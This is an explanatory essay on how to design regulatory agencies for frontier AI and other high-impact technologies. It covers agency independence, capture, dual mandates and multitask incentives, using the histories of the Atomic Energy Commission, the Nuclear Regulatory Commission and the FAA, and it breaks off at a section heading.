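# How to design agencies that govern frontier AI and other high-impact technologies

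## What has to be decided when a regulatory agency is created

A regulatory agency is a public body that writes detailed rules for an industry, checks whether companies follow them and penalises those that do not. Legislatures usually create one when a technology changes too quickly, or requires too much specialist knowledge, for lawmakers to write every rule themselves. The founding law sets the agency's mandate (its duties and aims) and determines who will lead it and who can overrule that person. Governments have created such agencies for nuclear power, aviation and finance, with mixed results, and some are considering one for frontier AI.

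Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write text, program computers and answer scientific questions, and its developer cannot list in advance everything users will do with it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that several researchers worry the next models could have capabilities that threaten public safety. Hatz also notes that AI develops fast and unpredictably, that it has uses across the whole economy, and that people disagree about its risks. Lawmakers can hardly write lasting rules for such a technology, which is the main argument for having a standing body write them instead. Bills in the US Congress would create such a body.

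Whoever drafts the founding law has four questions to answer:

- Independence: who appoints the agency's head, who can dismiss that person, and who can block the agency's rules?
- Scope: which products, companies and harms does the agency cover?
- Merger or separation: does the work go to a new body, to an existing department or to several agencies at once, and do the people who promote the industry also police it?
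- Priorities: how does the agency divide its staff and money between catastrophic risk, meaning a rare event with very large harm, such as a reactor meltdown, and routine risk, meaning a frequent harm that is small in each instance, such as consumer fraud?

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, divides the problem differently, into purpose, geography and capacity. Purpose covers four roles an AI institution can play: a coordinator aligns the work of other bodies, an analyser gathers evidence and finds gaps, a developer drafts policies to fill them, and an investigator checks whether companies or governments comply. Geography covers the institution's membership and jurisdiction. Capacity covers equipment and people. Stix points out that a regulator without its own engineers and computing power has to ask companies what is technically possible, and they may shape the answer to suit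 themselves. Stix does not discuss who may dismiss the head of the institution, or how it should weigh rare disasters against daily complaints.

Stix also explains that early choices matter because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and because governments in a crisis turn to the bodies they already have. Creating a new agency may be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one. Putting several roles in one body saves time that separate bodies would spend keeping each other informed, though a large institution may adapt more slowly than a network of small ones.

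An agency's scope is harder to define for AI than for reactors or aircraft, which anyone can recognise. Seanhenry VanDyke, whose remarks appear in the Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, warns that an agency created with chatbots in mind could drift into regulating search results and smart-home devices, and that a vague boundary could lead to decades of lawsuits. VanDyke also argues that Congress would struggle to write a law that covers unforeseen dangers. If the law names only the hazards known today, US courts may stop the agency from acting on a new one, because they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. If the law instead covers any serious risk that may appear, courts may strike it down for giving away Congress's power to legislate. VanDyke tentatively suggests a permanent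 congressional committee with expert staff, which could update the law quickly.

### The tools of independence

In the United States, an independent agency is one that Congress has placed outside the president's direct control, usually under a commission of several members. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) compared 81 federal agencies and found no feature shared by all those called independent. Congress chooses from a set of tools for limiting the president's control, so agencies differ in how independent they are.

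Removal protection, the best known of these tools, is a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Of the 81 agencies, 23 had it in their statutes. It deters dismissal mainly because the president has to allege a cause, the press notices, and the official may sue. When Datla and Revesz wrote, no recent president's dismissal of an official had led a court to interpret such a clause, so the protection rested largely on presidential caution. President Trump abandoned that caution in his second term, which opened with a wave of forced removals, some in clear violation of limits that Congress had set (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025, *Testing the Independence Hypothesis*). How much of this tool remains available now depends on the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

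Fixed terms set a normal length of service, so a president who cuts one short has a decision to explain when asking the Senate to confirm a successor. Staggered terms end in different years, so a new president inherits commissioners whom earlier presidents chose, and newcomers can learn from colleagues who stay. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered terms of fourteen years, and members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve staggered terms of five. But officials who serve for a long time may come to depend on their staff or on the interest groups they meet every week. The president can still influence the agency through the chair, who generally controls the agenda and personnel and whom the president can usually demote at will.

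Party-balance rules limit how many commissioners may come from one party. They are meant to keep an opposing view on the commission and to make partisan decisions look bad. About half of the multi-member agencies in the survey had such a rule. Datla and Revesz point out that these rules can backfire. If a five-member commission needs three members to act and has two empty seats, one of them reserved by law for the opposing party, the president has little reason to fill that seat because the three remaining members can still act.

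If an agency is funded through fees or another source outside the annual budget, politicians can't threaten to cut off its money to punish a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded this way. A weaker protection is to let an agency send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that members of Congress can see what the president's staff took out. But independence can also leave an agency with less money. One study that Datla and Revesz cite found that between 1970 and 1976 the budgets of independent commissions grew by an average of 5%, compared with 12% for regulators under presidential control.

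An agency with the power to litigate independently can take its cases to court with its own lawyers. Most US agencies must rely on the Justice Department, which can decline a case or argue it differently than the agency would. Research in the same survey found some conflict between the agency and the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, in roughly 27% of the Court's cases about how to interpret an agency's statute.

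An agency exempt from White House regulatory review does not have to submit draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before issuing them. Independent agencies long had this exemption, until President Trump extended the review to them by executive order in February 2025. Datla and Revesz had already argued that a president may do so unless a statute forbids it, so drafters who want a lasting exemption have to write it into the law. Laura Stanley, on the same Federalist Society panel as VanDyke, however, wanted an AI regulator to answer to OIRA, because experts in computer science do not necessarily understand how a rule will affect the rest of the economy.

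The last two tools protect the organisation below its leaders. Civil-service rules make it hard to dismiss, demote or underpay career staff, so an inspector can report an unwelcome finding and keep the job. A duty to publish exposes pressure from any source. The agency may have to publish draft rules and invite comments, or disclose private contacts about a pending case. The duty can also apply to the president. Some statutes let the president dismiss an official at will but require the president to tell Congress why.

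### Capture and the dual mandate

Most of these tools protect an agency from the president, who is only one source of pressure. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, observes that the right structure depends on what the agency should be independent from. For a regulator, that is most obviously the industry it regulates. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve that industry instead of the public, and Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, traces it to lopsided political pressure. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a rule will send lawyers to every meeting, while the rule affects each member of the public too little for them to attend one.

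Formal independence is a weak defence against capture. Datla and Revesz relate that by the 1960s critics had found capture and poor decisions in independent commissions as well as in ordinary departments, and that some proposed more presidential control to fix this. Chapters in a Tobin Project volume on preventing capture favour narrower measures, including consulting a wide range of outside experts and employing staff to argue against the agency's view.

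A dual mandate requires one agency both to promote an industry and to keep it safe. Japan's former nuclear safety agency had one, according to a Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*. Officials with a dual mandate can favour the industry while doing exactly what the law requires. This is easily confused with capture, in which an agency departs from the law that governs it.

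### Why an agency neglects some of its goals

Even honest officials under no pressure from industry will tend to neglect part of a mixed mandate. The reasoning comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who gives a worker several tasks and sees only imperfect measures of the results. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate *a*₁ for each unit of measured success on task one and *a*₂ on task two. Errors in measurement make the pay uncertain, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. If the two errors are unrelated, the compensation comes to

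½*r*(*a*₁²*v*₁ + *a*₂²*v*₂),

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the errors. The worse the measure of task two, the larger *v*₂ becomes, and the more it costs to reward that task. So the employer lowers *a*₂, an hour on task one now pays better, and the worker's attention moves there.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but critics feared that they would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be the better contract here. The other remedy is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and is strongly rewarded for them, while someone else does the rest.

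Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this to government, with Congress as the employer. Congress cannot pay an agency by results, but it can call the head to an unpleasant hearing, change the budget or take away part of the jurisdiction. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it also conflicts with one that is easier to measure. If work on one goal makes the other easier, officials have a reason to pursue both. The US Food and Drug Administration's goals conflict, because it has to approve new drugs promptly and also ensure they are safe. The prediction holds even if the staff share Congress's goals, so long as Congress cannot be sure of that and has to judge them by results. Removal protection and a fixed term do not solve this problem.

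One remedy for competing goals is to split the agency, as the advice about redrawing jobs suggests, but Biber doubts that this is often feasible, because a single decision about a forest or a drug may affect all the goals at once. *Clarity or collaboration (2017)* argues formally that although competing missions blur an agency's priorities, splitting the agency may lose coordination that the tasks behind those missions need. Congress can also give a second agency the right to comment on the first one's decisions, or the power to block them. Biber expects the power to block to work better, but also to lead to more litigation or take up more of the politicians' own time.

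### An invented example

Preventing catastrophe is an extreme case of a goal that is hard to measure. In a hypothetical case, an agency oversees a technology whose routine harms cost $100 million a year, in 10,000 complaints of $10,000 each. The technology also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe, which is its probability multiplied by its cost, is $1 billion a year, or ten times the routine harm.

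The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The head of the agency and their successor will almost certainly both serve full terms without seeing the event that accounts for most of the expected harm. Over the same decade, the agency will receive 100,000 complaints. Reporters will write about them, and members of Congress will raise them at budget hearings.

The agency might have to choose between two programmes that cost the same. A complaints programme would halve the routine harm, saving $50 million a year, and visibly cut complaints from 10,000 to 5,000. A safety programme would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. This would save twice as much, $100 million a year in expected losses, but it would raise the chance of a decade without a catastrophe only from 99.0% to 99.1%, so no auditor could tell from the agency's record whether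 the programme had worked.

The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because nobody can check the 0.1% either. If the true chance were 0.001% a year, the expected loss would be $10 million, a tenth of the routine harm, and the chance of a quiet decade would be 99.99%. A quiet decade is nearly as likely at 0.1%, so living through one would do little to show which figure is right. An agency can therefore become absorbed in preparing for a feared catastrophe at the expense of its daily work. This is most likely just after a shock, when politicians want proof of readiness and will accept what they can count, such as exercises held, plans filed and equipment bought. The agency then shifts effort to those activities, for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave, and people with ordinary complaints wait longer. Preparation for the catastrophe may suffer too, if inspectors had been learning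 which companies cut corners by handling small faults every week.

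## The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: separating promotion from safety

From 1954 to 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress had founded the AEC in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons programme, under five commissioners with five-year terms. The 1946 law kept nuclear technology almost entirely in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC two more duties: to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants, and to protect the public from the radiation those plants might release. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, an official history (Walker, 2000), calls the AEC's three functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

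Congress was in a hurry because its members feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. Electricity companies were more hesitant, because a reactor would cost far more than a coal plant and nobody could rule out a disastrous accident. The AEC therefore had to coax them with subsidised research and free loans of nuclear fuel, and its officials worried that strict rules would scare them off. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said his great fear was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

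The AEC's overseers in Congress also pressed it to get reactors built faster. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as unusually powerful and the only committee that oversaw the AEC. In 1956, two committee members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six reactors itself because they thought private industry was too slow. The bill failed narrowly, and the AEC then had to show that private companies were building reactors.

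### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named Fermi 1, would be a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had much less experience with such reactors than with water-cooled ones. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that only two months earlier, part of the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test, in an incident that lasted two seconds. In a stable reactor, the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up. In the Idaho reactor, the fuel rods bowed as they heated, which sped the reaction up, and an operator who had misunderstood an order used the slower of two shutdown mechanisms.

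A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed each design. On 6 June 1956 the committee told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the Detroit reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It could not say whether even a larger research programme would resolve this by the company's planned start date for operation. Some members wanted a prototype built at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, explained that experiments could answer the questions engineers already had, but a prototype would reveal problems nobody had anticipated.

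The public learned of this advice through a quarrel over the budget. At a House hearing in late June, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee taunted the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, by saying that the Detroit company had no intention of building its reactor any time soon. Strauss replied that it would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisory committee's conclusions aloud to show that the AEC needed more money for research. He then told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, about the letter. Anderson asked for a copy. The AEC sent one with a request to keep it confidential, and Anderson sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused.

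The AEC's licensing staff was more optimistic than the outside experts. The company had by then promised to carry out many of the tests the experts wanted, and the staff believed that the building around the reactor could contain the worst credible accident. In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to stress that the company would have to resolve the safety questions before it could run the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would ordinarily have wanted reasonable assurance of safety first, but said that waiting for it "might delay a very important program".

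The decision was easier to defend than the secrecy, because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down and the AEC could still refuse the operating licence. The advisory committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that in his view the AEC had not gone against their advice. Two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies melted in an accident in 1966, but no radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. Still, a regulator that urged a company to build a plant will find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company has spent its money.

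Walker attributes the permit to progress being easier to see than safety. A reactor under construction was tangible proof that the AEC's policy was working, whereas safety was a matter of judgement. Officials found it easier to assume that research would eventually answer the safety questions than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. Safety seemed less immediate to them, though not less important. This fits Biber's prediction about goals that are hard to measure.

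### Half measures, 1957 to 1963

After the Fermi 1 dispute, Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the advisory committee into law, required the committee to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three reforms, but Anderson had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners for $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered.

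Inside the AEC, the staff who wrote and enforced the safety rules worked under the general manager, A. R. Luedecke, who also ran the weapons and development programmes. In 1961 Commissioner Loren Olson argued that it was wrong in principle for people with promotional duties to supervise regulators, and that Luedecke, with thirteen officers reporting to him, could not give regulation proper attention. Luedecke objected that a separate line of command would duplicate support staff and leave the commissioners to coordinate the two sides themselves. The AEC sided with Olson and in March 1961 appointed a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commissioners. By the end of 1963 the regulatory staff also had separate offices in Bethesda, Maryland.

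Mazuzan and Walker add that the commissioners acted partly because the Joint Committee might otherwise have imposed something worse, perhaps two separate agencies. Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, had just concluded in a study for the University of Michigan that a full split was the only acceptable option. President Kennedy, however, said he saw a "fair balance" between development and regulation, and hardly any of the 33 industry leaders and scholars who replied to the Joint Committee's request for comments favoured a separate agency. In 1962 Congress instead allowed the AEC to hold hearings before three-member licensing boards made up of technical experts and a specialist in legal procedure. Until then, a single examiner, a lawyer without technical training, had decided whether the evidence on a reactor's safety was good enough.

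After these changes, the same five commissioners still approved licences, set the research budget and promoted reactors. The arrangement came under strain when reactor orders rose sharply in the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its caseload grew by about 600%. By Walker's figures, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Utilities were furious, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

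Environmentalists were angry that the AEC refused to regulate the warm water that nuclear plants release into rivers and lakes, which can harm fish. The AEC's lawyers argued that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to widen the AEC's powers, the agency opposed them unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because the extra cost would have put nuclear power at a disadvantage. That may have been fair to the industry, but a safety regulator would not normally consider its industry's market share. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had also read a new environmental law far too narrowly, and wrote that the agency's procedures made "a mockery of the Act".

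### The emergency cooling hearings

The most damaging dispute was over what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. Fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, an emergency core cooling system would have to flood the core quickly, or the fuel would melt. In the small reactors of the 1950s, experts were confident that even if the fuel melted, the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold in the radioactivity. Utilities then began ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts before any plant of more than about 200 had operated. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a molten core in one of these larger plants might break through the containment, so protecting the public now depended on the emergency cooling.

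The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out whether such systems worked. The project was poorly managed and ran years late, and the AEC moved money from it and other safety research on existing designs to breeder reactor development. The advisory committee and the regulatory staff complained. The director of regulation reported directly to the commissioners but could not stop them from diverting the safety money.

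In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, heated by electricity. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result showed that the calculations engineers had relied on could be badly wrong. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and in the layout of its channels.

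The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. For a time the AEC withheld the results even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower temperatures. When news of the tests spread, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, attacked the rules as vague, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

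The AEC then held public hearings on emergency cooling, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings began in January 1972, took 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made a few small but important changes to the interim one. Walker judges that the AEC lost credibility because it hurried to protect public confidence when it should have admitted that the problem might be serious. He also notes that the uproar hid how often the regulatory staff had imposed requirements against the industry's wishes. The staff had always believed that the basic design was sound, but the public had little reason to trust that judgment from an agency that also promoted nuclear power.

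### What Congress divided in 1974

By then the AEC's leaders were distancing themselves from the industry. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told a meeting of nuclear companies not to expect the agency to fight their political and commercial battles and said its role was to be a referee. In 1973 L. Manning Muntzing, who had succeeded Price as director of regulation, testified that the time had come for a separate regulatory commission. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) quotes him as saying that there was "almost uniform agreement" on this among those who had studied the problem.

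The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* records that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate its safety. Their reasons differed. Critics said that the AEC was a fox guarding the henhouse, and they wanted a tougher regulator. Nixon wanted a faster one, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 he asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and so, presumably, license them sooner. Neither side had to say what the new regulator should do when safety and speed conflicted.

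President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC ceased to exist the following January. Its licensing, rule-writing and inspection work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its laboratories, weapons work and reactor development went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Like the AEC, the NRC was led by five commissioners. The law gave them removal protection and allowed no more than three from one party.

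The separation was not complete. The Department of Energy still both develops and authorises reactors for the government's own research. For commercial plants, however, separation became an international norm. The United States later ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which each member country must keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

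### Three Mile Island

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work and many of the AEC's ideas about which accidents to expect. The NRC's first lesson came in March 1975, when a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Engineers had installed backup systems so that one failure would not matter, but a single fire could reach the cables of several systems at once.

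In October 1975 the NRC published a study that the AEC had commissioned from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a severe accident by tracing how individual failures could combine. They concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics objected that the team had missed many possible sequences of failures and that the study's summary claimed more than the data could support. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979. But Longstreth and colleagues report that, according to later work, the detailed analysis had correctly pointed to the kind of risk that was about to cause an accident.

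On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling system, which had caused much argument in 1972, started as its designers had intended, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle. For several hours they failed to recognise what was happening, and about half the core melted. The system worked once the operators restored its flow. The containment held, and by one estimate only about 15 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped.

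The AEC and then the NRC had assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, a minor mechanical fault and human error caused the loss of coolant. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. One of its main criticisms was that regulators and companies had focused on large breaks, believing that a plant able to survive the largest could cope with anything smaller. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, but a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to make things better or worse. Years of work on large breaks had therefore done little to prepare for small ones. The Kemeny Commission wanted far more attention to operators' training, the layout of control rooms and how people and machines worked together.

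In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time. The NRC had no system for spotting such warnings and passing the lessons on to other plants. After the accident, it created an office to collect and study operating data, and it stationed at least two inspectors at every site. The industry also set up its own inspection body.

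In this case, routine faults were the best available evidence about a catastrophe. The NRC would have learned more about the next serious accident by following up a stuck valve in Ohio than it did from another calculation about broken pipes. It mistakenly concentrated on one dramatic scenario that engineers could define and analyse in advance.

The Kemeny Commission also found that separating the AEC's functions had not fully changed the attitudes of its staff. The NRC focused more on licensing new plants than on the safety of operating ones, and "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key offices below the top (quoted in Longstreth and colleagues). The new law had ended the duty to promote nuclear power, but four years later many of the people who had worked under that duty were still on the staff.

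### Five commissioners or one administrator

The investigators were just as critical of the NRC's leadership. They could not establish exactly what the five commissioners were supposed to do, and found that the commissioners were unsure too. The staff worked in separate offices that communicated poorly, and nobody was clearly in charge during the accident. The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator appointed by the president.

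The idea of a single head was almost twenty years old. In 1961 officials at the Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw federal spending and organisation, had wanted one for the AEC because they thought one person would be more efficient and more responsive to the president. Mazuzan and Walker show that the officials expected resistance from the Joint Committee, which would lose some of its control over the agency. The case for a commission was that decisions about such a dangerous technology needed deliberation among people with different views. A company or politician also has more people to win over when a group makes the decisions.

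Carter's 1980 reorganization plan was a compromise. It left the five commissioners jointly in charge of policy, rules and legal decisions, but made the chair the NRC's chief executive and spokesperson, with authority over the staff's daily work and sole command in an emergency. This addressed the confusion of March 1979, when the agency's structure had made it hard to decide quickly.

Separating promotion from safety did not make the NRC's commissioners agree or vote promptly. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* reports that their votes have taken much longer since about 2016 and rarely meet the agency's own deadlines. The institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, blames the voting procedure. Three of the five commissioners make a quorum, so when two seats are empty, any remaining commissioner can block a decision by not voting, without explaining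 a dissent. A law that creates a commission could prevent this by setting a deadline after which the votes already cast decide the matter.

### The cost of caution

After Three Mile Island the NRC became much stricter. It stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, rewrote its rules on training and emergency planning, and in 1987 issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Plant operators complained in a 1981 survey that the stream of new orders distracted them from running their reactors safely. Licensing also became much slower. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, Unit 1 took six years to get from its construction permit (June 1970) to its operating licence (July 1976), while Unit 2 took more than thirteen (May 1974 to August 1987).

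Since then, the most common criticism of the NRC has been that it is too cautious, the opposite of the criticism that destroyed the AEC. Officials will be blamed if they approve a reactor that later fails, but if they delay a safe one, coal or gas plants generate the electricity instead and nobody traces the pollution back to the licensing decision. An agency responsible only for safety therefore has a reason to request more analysis whenever it is in doubt. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the NRC made this worse by how it interpreted the law. Congress declared in 1954 that nuclear energy should make the greatest possible contribution to the general welfare, but after 1974 the NRC treated that goal almost entirely as a matter of preventing accidents. Because it was not supposed to promote nuclear power, it concluded that it could not weigh the benefits at all.

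Preparing an application has also become very expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The NRC's review fees are a small part of such a sum. Most of it pays for the engineering and testing behind the application, some of which a careful company would have to do under any regulator.

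Complaints that the NRC is too strict are hard to assess because those who make them stand to gain from looser regulation. In 1994 a study by the consultants Towers Perrin, commissioned by nuclear utilities, found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution from the NRC when they did not go along. But a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on what mattered most for safety. In 1997 the inspector general criticised the NRC for strictly enforcing minor rules, while auditors working for Congress criticised it for tolerating real safety problems at some plants. Both criticisms could be right, because inspectors who spend their time on paperwork violations have less time to notice failing equipment.

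The main reply to the charge of over-caution is that regulation did not stop Americans from building reactors. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, when construction costs were already climbing, a year before Three Mile Island. The NRC then issued full-power licences to more than forty reactors in the nine years from August 1980, so companies that persisted got their plants. When utilities showed interest again in the early 2000s, Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds to handle the applications. Soon afterwards, the expansion of shale drilling made natural gas cheap, and most of the projects stalled.

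The licences from that period are the best evidence for this reply, because the reactors they covered were not held back by a lack of permission. According to Ponangi and Lutz, the NRC has issued fourteen combined licences, each of which allows a company to build and then operate a reactor. By the end of 2024 only two of those reactors were running, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Their owners applied for licences in 2008 and received them in 2012, but did not start the reactors until 2023 and 2024, after the cost had risen to more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Companies abandoned two other licensed reactors in South Carolina partway through construction, and the remaining ten never got that far.

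The NRC may still bear some responsibility. The fourteen were large water-cooled reactors of types it knew well, and companies with unfamiliar designs may have given up before they applied. Regulation also affects financing. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest owes $400 million for each year of delay, so a slow or unpredictable review makes lenders more cautious, and the accounts will show this as a financing problem. Cheap gas explains much of why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 2010s, but not why the second unit at Beaver Valley took twice as long as the first. The second unit was under construction when the NRC rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island, though some of the delay may have come from the utility's own troubles.

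### The ADVANCE Act

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 with support from both parties, gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The law also ordered the NRC to prepare guidance for very small reactors, make it easier to build on former industrial sites and strengthen its workforce.

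The NRC still has to ensure adequate protection of the public and has no duty to promote building reactors, so Congress did not restore the AEC's dual mandate. The word "unnecessarily" allows any limit that safety requires, but the agency now has to treat needless delay as its own failure. The Breakthrough Institute reads the Act more broadly, as requiring the NRC to consider benefits in every major decision. It reports that even after the Act passed, the NRC's general counsel maintained that the commission had no authority to do this.

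If the broader reading prevails, the agency will need a method for weighing benefits against risks. The institute proposes treating safety as a threshold. Officials would reject any design that fails the safety standard, however useful it would be, and compare costs and benefits only among the options that pass. This would prevent an open trade of safety for speed, but whoever sets the threshold would still face the hardest question, which is how strict to make it. A stricter standard always means giving up some benefits, and critics accuse the NRC of ignoring those losses.

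The new goal is also much easier to measure than the old one because members of Congress can count the months an application takes. In 1956, under similar pressure, the AEC's commissioners gave more weight to the visible start of construction than to doubts that nobody could quantify. The NRC's commissioners had not adopted a new mission statement by the end of 2024.

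## The Federal Aviation Administration and the offshore drilling regulator: the limits of separating duties

Congress ended the dual mandate in nuclear power by dividing the agency that held it. In aviation, Congress amended the regulator's legal duty to promote the industry but left the agency whole. In offshore drilling, the Interior Department divided its regulator in 2010 and 2011, then put most of it back together in 2026. The aviation and drilling cases help test whether removing a conflicting duty makes a regulator work better.

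### The promotional duty in aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department. As Lunken writes in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the Act required the agency to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety, and to encourage civil aviation in general.

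On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out on ValuJet flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators on the plane without making them safe. These canisters make oxygen by a chemical reaction and get very hot. The cargo hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher. Its designers had expected any fire in the sealed space to use up the oxygen and go out, but the canisters supplied more. ValuJet was a low-cost airline that had grown very quickly. That February, FAA staff had recommended that it go through certification again, but the agency instead opened a four-month special inspection and let the airline keep flying.

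Critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and some legal scholars argued that no agency could both protect passengers and promote airlines. In June the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety and only safety" (quoted by Senator Olympia Snowe in the Congressional Record, 1996).

Congress responded in October with the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996. The section titled "Elimination of dual mandate" changes only a few phrases. It names safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce, and it deletes "promoting" from a list of aims but leaves "encouraging" in place. Snowe told the Senate that safety would now be the agency's sole mission. But the negotiators who had merged the House and Senate bills said they did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions, and wanted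 only to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict.

The 1996 law is a poor test of what happens when a regulator loses its promotional duty, because the FAA never fully lost that duty. The House bill would have removed the promotional wording from the clause that sets out the duties of the FAA's head, but the negotiators chose the Senate's version, which kept the wording and added safety beside it. The U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still requires the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

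### Why accident investigators have their own agency

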